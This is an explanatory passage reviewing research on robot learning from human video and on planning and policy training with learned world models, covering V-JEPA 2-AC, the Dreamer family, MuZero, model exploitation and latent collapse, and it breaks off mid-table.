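Hand movements in video from a head-mounted camera can also substitute for recorded commands. Software can estimate the position of the wrist and fingers in each frame, and a network can learn to predict their movements as if they were a robot's actions. The software also estimates how the camera moved, so it can tell head turns from hand movements.

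In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy this way on 20,854 hours of video from homes, shops, workshops and other places. They recorded each wrist movement relative to the wrist's starting pose, and converted 21 points on the human hand into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 movable joints. The policy learned to predict chunks of these movements from an image and a written instruction.

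The policy then trained on 344 tabletop tasks that both people and a remotely operated robot had performed in front of matching cameras. This stage used about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data. Finally, the policy trained on robot demonstrations of the test tasks, with 20 for rolling up a shirt and 100 each for sorting cards, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing bottle caps and transferring liquid with a syringe.

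The researchers compared this policy with one that had no pretraining and one that had only the middle stage. Pretraining on human video without the middle stage beat no pretraining on every task, and beat the middle stage alone on most. The full sequence did best, with a reported average success rate 54% better than with no pretraining. Without the middle stage, increasing the amount of video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours raised the average score, which gives credit for partly completed tasks, from 0.30 to 0.71.

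Finger movements were essential. Policies pretrained on wrist movements alone did poorly on all the tasks, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too early.

### Video with and without the labels

The *EgoScale* comparisons don't separate the effect of watching people from the effect of the hand-movement labels. *Being-H0.7* (BeingBeyond Team, 2026), a policy pretrained on human and robot data, outperformed three others in all five groups of real-robot tests, but those tests compared complete systems, so they can't show what the human video contributed either.

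In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) added the signals one at a time. Their system is a world action model, a robot policy trained to predict both future video and actions. They pretrained it on 7,831 hours of human video, as well as robot and simulation data. They tested each version 20 times on each of four real tasks, including dealing cards and picking up eggs.

| Human data used in pretraining | Success rate | Successes in 80 trials |
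|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 40 |
| Video only | 52.5% | 42 |
| Video and arm movements | 56.3% | 45 |
| Video, arm and finger movements | 65.0% | 52 |

Two extra successes in 80 trials could easily be chance, so these tests are little evidence that the video alone helped. Even the full gain of 12 is modest for so few trials, but a much larger test in simulation supports the same conclusion. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, pretrained two versions of a world action model on the same 1,000 hours of human video. One learned only to predict the video, while the other also learned to predict hand movements for about half of it. Both then trained on the same robot demonstrations and attempted 50 tasks, 50 times each, under three conditions.

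| Test condition | Video only | Video and hand movements |
|---|---|---|
| Same scenes as the demonstrations | 70.4% | 75.2% |
| New backgrounds and table surfaces | 13.0% | 34.8% |
| New backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table height | 3.6% | 16.3% |

Longer pretraining on video alone left the results in new scenes almost unchanged, whereas the version with hand movements kept improving.

Both teams built their policies on Wan2.2, a video generator that had already learned to predict video. Their experiments therefore measure what extra human video adds to a network that had already learned a good deal about how scenes change. A network without that training might gain more. Both teams also used general recordings of human activity rather than video of the robot's specific task.

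### How much robot data is still needed

Human video with hand movements can replace many robot demonstrations, especially when the scene changes. In new backgrounds, the *Open-HumanWAM* policy pretrained on 5,000 hours of this video did better with 5 demonstrations per task than a policy without human video did with 50. In familiar scenes with 10 demonstrations per task, the same pretraining raised the success rate from 34.5% to 50.1%, so the robot still failed about half the time.

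Much larger amounts of video continued to help in unfamiliar conditions. In a stronger version of the model, 50,000 hours of human video raised success from 29.2% to 73.2% with new backgrounds and from 7.7% to 42.9% in the hardest condition. In familiar scenes, the policy already succeeded 87.9% of the time without human video, and no amount of it added much more than a percentage point. Success rose faster with additional hours when the added video showed new tasks and places than when it repeated the same ones.

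Zheng and colleagues used only one robot demonstration for each new task. Their policy scored 0.88 on folding a shirt and 0.55 on unscrewing water bottles, but it was also trained on 100 human demonstrations of the shirt task and 100 for each of three bottles, all recorded to match the robot's setup. Policies trained without the large-scale human video, or without the middle stage and its 4 hours of robot data, failed.

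A robot can also attempt a task without any demonstrations of it, but so far this has required a lot of robot data from other tasks. Ma, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 14,600 hours of robot recordings and gave it a picture of the desired result for each of 20 real tasks. The model succeeded in 20.0% of attempts, and adding 45,900 hours of human data raised this to 30.5%.

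## How does a learned model of the world choose actions?

A robot's world model may correctly predict that one movement will put a cup on the shelf and another will drop it on the floor, but the robot has no basis for choosing the first movement until something scores the outcomes.

Some world models supply the score themselves. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write such a model as the probability distribution

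p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here s is the latent state, o is the observation, r is the reward and a is the action. A model trained on recordings that include rewards can learn to predict all of these. If the recordings don't include rewards, the model can learn only what happens next, so the designer must add a score, such as the distance between the predicted result and a picture of the goal.

An agent can use scored predictions to search for good actions each time it has to decide. Alternatively, it can train a policy inside the model beforehand and then act without searching. (World action models, which generate actions together with video, are a separate design.)

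### Planning before every action

*Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018) gave an early demonstration of planning with a learned model on a real robot. The robot's arm collected data by moving at random among hundreds of objects, without any reward. A network trained on the recordings learned to predict the next camera images from the current image and a planned sequence of actions.

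A person could then set a task by clicking on an object and its target position, adding a picture of the goal, or supplying a few examples of success to train a classifier. For a clicked object, the planner scored each plan by the expected distance between the object and its target, summed over all the predicted steps, and lower scores were better. A plan that moved the object toward the target therefore scored better than one that left it alone, even if the object could not reach the target within the planned steps.

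Comparing the predicted image with the goal picture pixel by pixel works badly. Suppose the arm fills 5,000 pixels and the object fills 200. Moving the arm to its place in the picture then removes about 25 times as much error as moving the object. Ebert and colleagues report a common failure in which the arm matches the picture but the object stays where it was.

The robot did not carry out a whole plan. It used model predictive control, which repeats a short loop:

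1. Observe the current situation.
2. Predict and score the results of many candidate action sequences.
3. Execute the first action of the best sequence.
4. Observe the result and plan again from there.

Replanning limits the harm from wrong predictions. If the model predicts that a push will move the cup 5 centimetres and the cup moves only 3, the next plan starts from the cup's actual position.

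### The cross-entropy method

Even inside a model, a robot can't try every sequence. With four possible actions at each step, there are almost 17 million sequences of 12 actions, and with continuous actions there are infinitely many. The cross-entropy method samples a manageable number of sequences, keeps the best, and concentrates the next round of sampling around them.

Suppose a robot's hand slides along a rail from 0 towards a goal at 6 centimetres. The model predicts that each new position will be the old one plus the chosen move, and the score is the predicted distance from the goal. The planner draws five moves from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4. It keeps the best two and uses their mean and standard deviation for the next curve.

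| Round | Moves sampled (cm) | Predicted distances from the goal | Best two moves | New mean | New standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5, −1, 2, 4, 7 | 11, 7, 4, 2, 1 | 4, 7 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.5, 5, 6, 6.5, 8 | 2.5, 1, 0, 0.5, 2 | 6, 6.5 | 6.25 | 0.25 |

If the planner stops here, the robot executes the final mean, a move of 6.25 centimetres. If the rail sticks and the hand moves only 5 centimetres, the next camera image shows its actual position, and a new search finds a further move of about 1 centimetre. When a plan contains several actions, each step has its own mean and standard deviation, and the planner scores whole sequences.

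### Planning with V-JEPA 2-AC

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) used this method to control robot arms with a model that had learned mostly from internet video. They first trained an encoder, a network with up to a billion parameters, on more than a million hours of video. During this stage, which used no action data, they hid parts of each clip, and a second network learned to predict the encoder's summary of the hidden parts.

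They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of about 300 million parameters that takes actions into account (AC stands for "action-conditioned"). This stage used less than 62 hours of video from the DROID collection of robot-arm recordings. They used no rewards or task descriptions, and they included failed attempts. They calculated each action from the change in the hand's position and orientation and in the gripper's opening between two frames a quarter of a second apart.

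Let z₁, z₂ and so on be the encoder's summaries of successive frames, and let P be the predictor. Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first measures predictions one step ahead, always starting from real frames:

one-step loss = average of |P(z₁, …, zₖ; a₁, …, aₖ) − zₖ₊₁|

During planning, however, the predictor may have to continue from its own output, which contains errors. The second loss prepares it for this by feeding the first prediction back in:

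two-step loss = |P(P(z₁, a₁), a₂) − z₃|

The predictor also receives the hand's position, which these formulas leave out.

To set a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The frozen encoder turns it into a summary z_goal, and the score of a plan is

|predicted summary after the plan − z_goal|

The robot uses the cross-entropy method to search for actions with a low score, executes one and plans again. The researchers limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were rare in the training data.

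The score does not need to be exact. In one reaching test, the hand had to move 10 centimetres, but the score was lowest for a movement of about 5 centimetres in the same direction. A robot that replans can cover the remaining distance with later actions.

### Trials in two unseen laboratories

Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID, without collecting any data from the robots there. In three reaching tests, the hand came within 4 centimetres of its goal.

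They compared it with Octo, a robot policy pretrained on more than a million robot trajectories. They had trained Octo further by behavioural cloning on all of DROID, with goal images as an extra input. The table gives average success rates over 20 trials per task, ten in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
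| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The two systems differ in their encoders and training data as well as in how they choose actions, so the results don't measure the benefit of planning alone. Pick-and-place includes a grasp, so it is puzzling that its success rates are higher than those for grasping alone. The tests used different goal pictures, though, and chance can strongly affect a success rate measured over 20 trials.

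A second comparison kept the planning method and changed the world model. Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, to predict the results of actions in DROID. In ten trials per task in one laboratory, the robot using Cosmos reached the target position 80% of the time and grasped the box 20% of the time, but it never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place. In the same laboratory, the robot using V-JEPA 2-AC completed 80% of the pick-and-place trials with the cup and 50% with the box.

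Speed partly explains the difference. On the same graphics processor, Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each action, evaluating 80 candidates in each of ten rounds. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with 800 candidates per round, which makes it about 150 times faster per candidate. Planning the 18 actions in a pick-and-place trial therefore took about 5 minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 minutes with Cosmos.

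People also helped the robot. For pick-and-place, they supplied three pictures showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The robot spent 4 steps on the first picture, 10 on the second and 4 on the third. These intermediate goals compensate for the model's limited planning range. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. The robot's base was often outside the camera's view, so the network had little evidence of which way a command would move the arm.

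### From searching to practising

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, which also plans with the cross-entropy method but scores plans by predicted reward. An encoder turns past images and actions into a latent state. A transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, and a small network called the reward head estimates the reward in each state. A decoder learns to reconstruct the camera image from the latent state, which provides far more training signal than the reward does. Planning doesn't need the decoder, because the reward head works directly on latent states.

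PlaNet starts with five episodes of random actions, then alternates between training its model and collecting new episodes by planning with it. To choose each action, it samples 1,000 sequences of 12 actions from bell curves, predicts their results, and refits the curves to the best 100. It does this ten times, so each choice takes 120,000 predicted steps.

PlaNet learned each of six simulated control tasks from 1,000 episodes. On most of them, it scored close to D4PG, a method without a world model that had used 100,000 episodes. On a walking task, PlaNet scored 951 and D4PG scored 968, out of a possible 1,000. PlaNet did better at running, 662 against 524, but worse at spinning an object with a finger, 700 against 985. Hafner and colleagues also ran the same search with the true simulator in place of the learned model. Scores rose by at most 132 points, so errors in the model lowered scores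 fairly little on these tasks.

The next system, Dreamer, kept the latent model but replaced the search with a trained policy. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, describe a cycle in which the agent:

1. acts with its current policy and records what happens;
2. trains the world model on all its recordings;
3. starts from latent states in those recordings and imagines short rollouts, in which the policy chooses the actions and the model predicts the results;
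4. trains the policy to increase the return in these rollouts, and a value function to predict that return.

The value function accounts for rewards that come after an imagined rollout ends. For a rollout of H steps, the estimated return is

R = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴV(s_H₊₁)

Dreamer averages several estimates of this kind, cut off after different numbers of steps. Suppose the cup robot imagines 16 steps with γ = 0.997, starting from a state with a value of 0.05. One rollout ends with the cup firmly in the hand, where the value is 0.4. All 16 predicted rewards are 0, but the estimated return is 0.997¹⁶ × 0.4, or 0.38. In another rollout, the robot knocks the cup over and ends in a state with a value of 0.02, so the return is about 0.02. Training makes the actions of the first rollout more likely because its return is above the starting value of 0.05, and those of the second less likely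 because its return is below it, although neither rollout reached the shelf.

The first version of Dreamer made all its predictions with neural networks, so the agent could calculate how a small change in an action would change the later states and their value, and adjust its policy accordingly.

After 5 million steps, Dreamer averaged 823 points on 20 control tasks, while PlaNet averaged 332. D4PG reached 786 after 100 million steps. Dreamer's advantage over PlaNet does not show that practising beats searching in general, because PlaNet also had no value function and ignored everything beyond its 12 planned steps.

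### Finding diamonds in Minecraft

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presented a third version, DreamerV3, which used the same settings for more than 150 tasks. Its world model learns to reconstruct each observation and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. It also learns to predict each latent state before receiving the corresponding image, because it receives no images during imagination. The researchers prevented different losses from shaping the latent state and found that performance depended much more on reconstruction than on predicting rewards and values.

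The hardest test was to find a diamond in Minecraft, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes. The agent received a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the diamond, and small rewards or penalties for changes in health. In every training run, it found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play at the game's 20 steps per second. Each run used one graphics processor for nine days. Three methods without a world model got no further than an iron pickaxe.

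DreamerV3 learned without human demonstrations, but Hafner and colleagues made the game easier. The agent could craft an item with a single command, and blocks broke within a few steps, so it did not have to discover by chance that it must hold a button down for hundreds of steps.

Dreamer 4 addresses a different problem, learning without practice in the real environment. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used 2,541 hours of recorded play by contractors hired by Baker and colleagues. They first trained a world model to predict the video from the players' actions. Next they added a policy trained to imitate the players and a reward head trained on records of events such as obtaining an item. Finally, they froze the world model and improved the policy by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts.

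The Dreamer 4 agent used an ordinary mouse and keyboard interface and had to break blocks at normal speed. In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, it made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and it found diamonds in 0.7%. A clone based on Gemma 3, a large vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. The policy that Baker and colleagues had cloned from YouTube video rarely progressed beyond making sticks. With imagined practice, the Dreamer 4 agent reached each of the four milestones compared both more often and faster than its own cloned policy did.

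| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 100 million steps of its own play | 2,541 hours of recorded human play |
| Source of rewards | The game, for 12 milestones | Events marked in the recordings, for 20 tasks |
| Controls | Single-command crafting, fast block breaking | Mouse and keyboard, normal speed |
| Diamonds | Found in every training run | Found in 0.7% of test episodes |

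During the tests, Dreamer 4 also received a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks leading to the diamond. People had divided the problem into stages for it, as they had for V-JEPA 2-AC with the goal pictures.

Most of the recordings did not need action labels. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of the model on all the video but gave them the players' actions for only part of it. With 100 hours of actions, the model gained 85% of the benefit of full labeling on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another.

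### What each use costs

V-JEPA 2-AC searches by evaluating 8,000 predictions before every action, while DreamerV3, which practises during training, acts with one pass through its policy and no lookahead. A trained policy is therefore better suited to a robot that must react within a fraction of a second. The heavy computation happens during training instead, and Dreamer 4 used between 256 and 1,024 specialised processors for it.

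Planning makes it easier to change the task. With V-JEPA 2-AC, a person only has to supply a picture of the new goal. A policy trained in imagination needs further training for a new goal, though this may not require new real experience if the model already covers the relevant situations.

Whether an agent needs reward data depends on how it scores predicted outcomes, not on whether it uses the scores to plan or to train a policy. PlaNet plans and Dreamer trains a policy, but both need recorded rewards to train their reward heads. V-JEPA 2-AC needs none because it scores outcomes by their distance from a goal image. However, someone must supply an image of the finished task, and it is hard to specify a requirement such as "carry the cup gently" with an image.

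The two uses can also work together. TD-MPC2, a later control method, combines a policy network with planning. Assran and colleagues suggest training a policy in imagination to give their planner a better starting point.

### When optimisation finds the model's mistakes

A plan can have a high predicted score because it is good or because the model overestimates it. Suppose 1,000 candidate plans would each succeed half the time, and the model's estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will average about 0.82, compared with about 0.65 if there were only ten candidates. The chosen plan succeeds half the time in both cases, so the larger search raises the prediction without improving the result.

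Researchers call this problem model exploitation, and *RENEW* (2026) describes it as the central vulnerability of reinforcement learning with a learned model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) but J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

where J is the expected return. Suppose placing a cup carefully succeeds 70% of the time and dropping it onto the shelf succeeds 20% of the time. If the recordings contain few drops, the model might predict 65% and 90%, and optimisation would then favour dropping the cup.

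The paper proves that such reversals are practically unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. If the set includes every policy that can change its behaviour over time, a model must rank them all in the same order as their real performance, rate them all equally, or reverse the order of at least one pair. The proof doesn't show that training will find the reversed pair, or that choosing the wrong policy will lose much reward.

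Shorter rollouts limit how serious a reversal can be. Suppose the model's predictions differ from reality at most 1% of the time at each step, and the only reward is 1 for success at the end. Over 10 steps, the chance of at least one wrong prediction is at most 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, so the predicted success rate of any policy is off by at most 0.096. The model must therefore rank two policies correctly if their true success rates differ by more than twice that amount, about 0.19. Over 50 steps, the difference must exceed about 0.79 for the same guarantee. The paper derives a similar safe horizon, within which a model cannot cause reversals larger than a chosen tolerance.

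The same model error affects planning and imagined practice differently. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a planner uses predictions to choose its next action, whereas imagined practice carries the errors into the policy and value function. A planning robot that wrongly expects dropped cups to land upright will drop one, observe the result and plan again from there. Replanning does not correct the model, so the robot will drop the next cup too unless it also trains on what happened. A policy trained in imagination may practise thousands of drops and earn a reward for nearly all of them, and so learn to drop cups habitually.

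*Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns to test whether its planner exploited errors in the learned model. On a simulated task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, the differences were small across three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that a short planning horizon and replanning at each step kept them small, but it made this comparison on only one task.

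Random errors in the predicted reward harm a policy less than systematic ones. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Training in Imagination* that reward noise with an average of zero leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, and that the extra variation it causes shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. But a learned model often repeats the same mistake, and averaging over more imagined rollouts doesn't remove it.

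### Limiting exploitation

New experience can correct such mistakes if it comes from the situations the policy now reaches. PlaNet did better on all six tasks when it collected data by planning than when it used only random actions, and it needed the planned data to succeed on three of them. DayDreamer also learned from new experience on physical robots, updating the model and policy while the robots worked. World-VLA-Loop, which trains robot policies inside a video model, adds rollouts from each updated policy to the video model's training data. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits. DAgger addresses the same problem in imitation learning, but it needs a person to label the new situations, whereas a world model can use the next observation as the label.

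When collecting new experience is too expensive or dangerous, designers can make the optimisation more cautious. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists short imagined rollouts, groups of models, and conservative objectives among the methods in use. The predictions of several models trained on the same data tend to be similar where the data are plentiful and differ where they are scarce, so a planner can treat plans as less reliable when the predictions differ. Conservative objectives lower the estimated value of behaviour that the recorded data do not support.

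Randomness in the model's predictions can also help. PlaNet failed to learn when Hafner and colleagues removed the random part of its latent state. They suggest the noise may add a safety margin, because a plan must then score well under slightly varying predictions.

Because Dreamer 4 could not collect new experience, the researchers took several precautions in its design. Half of its training data consisted of successful sequences, but they trained the video predictions only on the unselected half, because a model trained mainly on successes would predict success too often. They also prevented the current task from directly influencing the predictions. Otherwise the model might learn to predict diamonds whenever the task is to find them, whatever the agent does.

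A person then tested the world model by playing inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. In that earlier model, large structures appeared after the player had placed only a few blocks, so a policy trained in it could have been rewarded for a wall it had not built.

During imagined practice, a penalty also kept Dreamer 4's policy close to a frozen copy of the cloned policy. A policy that acts like the human players is more likely to stay in situations that the recordings cover, where the model's predictions are most reliable. But the penalty discourages good strategies that the players never used.

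## What should the model predict, and how far ahead is it useful?

Errors in a world model do harm only when they change which action the agent chooses. A model can be good for planning even if it mispredicts much of what a camera records, and a few errors can make a mostly accurate model useless. Designers can train the model to predict the pixels of the next image, the next latent state, or only the quantities that planning needs, such as rewards and values.

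### A moving background and a still key

Suppose a robot must pick up a key from a table in front of a window. Its camera image has 10,000 pixels. Leaves blowing in the wind fill 4,000 of them, and the key, which lies still until the hand reaches it, fills 20. The network is too small to model both, so one version predicts the leaves and omits the key, while another predicts the key and blurs the leaves. The table lists each version's squared error.

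| | Error on the leaves | Error on the key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf model | 4,000 × 0.01 = 40 | 20 × 0.5 = 10 | 50 |
| Key model | 4,000 × 0.04 = 160 | 0 | 160 |

The leaf model has less than a third of the error, so training on pixels selects it. But it can't distinguish a plan that lifts the key from one that closes the hand just beside it.

However, pixel targets supply the rich training signal that DreamerV3 relied on, and a person or another program can judge from a predicted image whether the task succeeded.

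### Predicting only reward and value

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define when a model is good enough for planning. Their definition uses the Bellman update, which estimates the value of a situation s from the next reward and the value of what follows:

T_π v(s) = E[r + γv(s′)]

The average is over the actions that policy π may choose and the situations s′ that may follow. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions v if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets.

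For example, suppose turning the key opens a door 70% of the time and the door otherwise jams. An open door is worth 1 and a jammed one 0. A model might predict that turning the key always leads to an imaginary situation worth 0.7. That situation never occurs, but the expected value is correct. Now add a second value function, for a task in which the door should stay shut. Under this function, an open door is worth 0, a jammed one 1 and the imaginary situation 0.5. The correct expected value is 0.3 but the model gives 0.5, so it is no longer equivalent. Grimm and colleagues prove that enlarging the sets of policies and functions never increases the number of equivalent models, and that only a perfect model is equivalent for all policies and all functions. The model can be simpler when the sets include only the policies and functions that planning will use.

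They also prove that the model that best fits the observed transitions may not be value equivalent, even when another candidate is. In small tasks such as catching a falling object and balancing a pole, models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than models trained to fit the transitions, especially when the models had little capacity.

The best-known example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced. One network turns past observations into a latent state. Another takes a latent state and an action and predicts the reward and the next latent state. A third estimates the value of each latent state and suggests a policy. Training follows recorded actions for five steps and minimises

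loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error)

The reward target is the reward the agent received. The value target is the final result in board games or, in Atari games, the next few rewards plus an estimate of the later ones. The policy target comes from a tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves and spends more time on the promising ones. The latent state need not contain enough information to redraw the board or the screen.

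MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, although it had to learn the consequences of rules that AlphaZero was given. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, against 1,920% for the best earlier method.

This success does not mean that MuZero's model is value equivalent. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero agents on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted rewards accurately over very short horizons, but the errors grew within the five or ten steps used in training, even for the policy that had collected the data. The errors were larger for action sequences that this policy rarely chose. Without the learned policy to guide the search, planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The policy speeds up the search, but it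 also keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. The researchers did not test Go, where MuZero still matched AlphaZero when both searched for 10 seconds per move instead of about 0.1.

Models that predict random outcomes have a further problem, which Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, analyse. Suppose a model can predict only "open" or "jammed" for the door, and gives "open" a probability of q. If training compares the value of one sampled prediction with the value of one real outcome, the expected squared error is

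0.3q + 0.7(1 − q) = 0.7 − 0.4q

This is lowest at q = 1, so the model learns to predict that the key always works. Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by subtracting the variance of the model's own predictions, here q(1 − q), which moves the minimum to the true value of 0.7. MuZero avoids this particular error because its model makes a single prediction for each action.

Value-based targets also make the model specific to the rewards it was trained on. A model trained only on rewards for fetching the key may omit a plant on the windowsill, and would need retraining with new rewards before the robot could use it to water the plant.

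### When a latent target collapses

A latent target needs no rewards and lets the model leave out the leaves. The usual loss, as in V-JEPA 2-AC, measures how far the predicted summary of the next image is from the encoder's own summary of it. If the encoder and predictor train together, the encoder can reduce this loss to zero by giving every image the same summary. The prediction is then always correct and contains no information. Researchers call this collapse, and they have several ways to prevent it:

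- **Freeze the encoder.** V-JEPA 2-AC does this, so its targets can't change during training. The model is then limited to what the encoder already represents.
- **Hold the target fixed during each update.** Training adjusts the prediction towards the next summary but does not adjust that summary towards the prediction. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves for a simplified model that this prevents collapse if the predictor also adapts faster than the encoder. Removing either condition brought signs of collapse in its experiments.
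- **Require varied summaries.** Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, project the summaries onto 1,024 random directions and penalise any departure from a bell curve along each one. A constant summary incurs a large penalty.
- **Recover the action.** *No Gaussian Required* (2026) uses inverse dynamics, in which successive summaries must reveal the action between them. Identical summaries cannot.

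Varied summaries can still omit information the agent needs. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* with a simulated robot that moves a cube. When they gave each episode a different still picture as its background and changed nothing else, planning success with LeWorldModel fell from 74% to 52%. The model's summaries could meet the bell-curve requirement by describing the background, which varies between episodes and is easy to predict within one. A small network trained to read the robot's position from the summaries had an average error of 13 centimetres, up from 2.7 before the change.

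Their remedy compares the predicted change with the changes leading to several frames from the same episode. These frames share a background, so they differ only in the robot and the cube. Success rose to 78%. In a test with several objects, it rose from 14% to 54%, although a model with a large frozen encoder reached 68%. The method measures similarity by how pixels move between frames and assumes a still background, so leaves blowing outside the window could distort this measure.

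### Easy to predict, hard to use

*The Right Future for Action* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three frozen encoders on recordings of simulated robot tasks. It measured how well one linear formula could predict the change in each encoder's features, and how well another could predict the robot's next 32 actions from the current features. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

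| Encoder | Predicting the change in features | Reading off the actions |
|---|---|---|
| VGGT (trained on 3D geometry) | 0.404 | 0.270 |
| V-JEPA 2 (trained on video prediction) | 0.152 | 0.432 |
| DINOv2 (trained on still images) | 0.126 | 0.410 |

The most predictable features revealed the least about the actions. This is evidence against choosing an encoder by how predictable its features are, but it doesn't establish which encoders are better for control, because a neural network might extract more from the features than a linear formula does.

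Designers can also combine targets. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) built an artificial world whose observations contain 2 numbers that respond to actions and 100 numbers of pure noise. An encoder trained only to reconstruct observations produced latent states that were as hard to predict as the raw data. An encoder trained only to capture what persists over time kept the 2 useful numbers but lost most of the rest. Combining the two objectives gave nearly 50 times less error in predicting the next latent state than reconstruction alone, and almost as good a reconstruction of the observation.

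### Measuring the plannable range

Even with a suitable target, predictions may guide action only a short way ahead. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) measured how far. They trained a predictor on each of five frozen encoders (V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA 2.1, VideoMAEv2, VideoPrism and DINOv2), and each predictor took the robot's actions into account. The main tests covered 16 tasks in Meta-World, a simulator in which a robot arm opens doors, presses buttons and moves objects. The predictors had not been trained on three of the tasks.

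The measurement has five steps:

1. Choose a moment in a successful run by an expert program.
2. Take the expert's next five control steps and 100 random sequences of the same length.
3. Use the world model to imagine where each sequence leads.
4. Score each sequence by how close it comes to the expert's observation L steps later.
5. Count the share of random sequences that score better than the expert's.

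The score in step 4 is

min over k = 1, …, 5 of [1 − cos(ẑₜ₊ₖ, zₜ₊L)]

where ẑ is a predicted latent state and z is the summary of the target observation. It is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The plannable range is the largest tested L at which, on average, no more than 10% of random sequences beat the expert's. The researchers calculated it from four tasks with doors and drawers. The table gives the share of random sequences that beat the expert's when the encoder was V-JEPA 2.1, including tests with longer rollouts.

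| Steps imagined | Target 5 steps ahead | Target 10 steps ahead | Target 20 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5.2% | 32.9% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 15.7% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With five-step rollouts, the range was ten steps for V-JEPA 2.1 and DINOv2 and five steps for the other three encoders. The expert needed between 16 and 53 steps to complete the 16 tasks.

A predictor 81 times larger made more accurate predictions but had the same range. Training the predictor on its own outputs for five steps instead of one increased the range for V-JEPA 2.1 from five steps to ten, but training for up to 20 steps did not increase it further.

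### A perfect predictor fails too

To separate prediction errors from other causes, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the world model with the simulator, which predicts every outcome exactly. They scored plans by the true distance of the hand and objects from their target positions. The planner still planned over five steps, and its target stayed a fixed number of steps ahead on an expert's run.

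| Predictor | Success, target 5 steps ahead | Success, target 20 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 92% | 41% |
| Learned model | 76% | 40% |

Better prediction helps when the target is near, but makes almost no difference when the target is far beyond the rollout. The problem then is scoring a short plan by its distance from the target.

For example, suppose the robot must pull a drawer out by 30 centimetres, and its hand starts 10 centimetres in front of the handle. In the target image, the drawer is open and the hand is holding the handle, 20 centimetres back from where the hand started. A short plan that only reaches for the handle increases the hand's distance from its target position from 20 to 30 centimetres. A plan that moves the hand straight to its target position scores better, even though it also leaves the drawer shut. If the rollout is long enough to include the pull,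 the plan that reaches for the handle scores better because both the hand and the drawer end up in the right place.

Changing the distance formula did not extend the range, and searching ten times as many candidates did not help on three tasks where the planner always failed. A better score would measure progress, for example by the number of steps remaining. The value functions in MuZero and Dreamer serve a similar purpose by estimating the reward still to come after a rollout ends. But such a score has to be learned well. Alrasheed and colleagues trained networks on demonstrations to score progress towards goals, and these networks controlled the robot no better than cosine distance did.

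### Reaching distant goals

The researchers then gave the V-JEPA 2.1 planner a picture of the completed task and compared several remedies, with 20 episodes for each of the 16 tasks.

| Method | Steps imagined | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Pure imagination, with no observations after the first | 5 | 23% |
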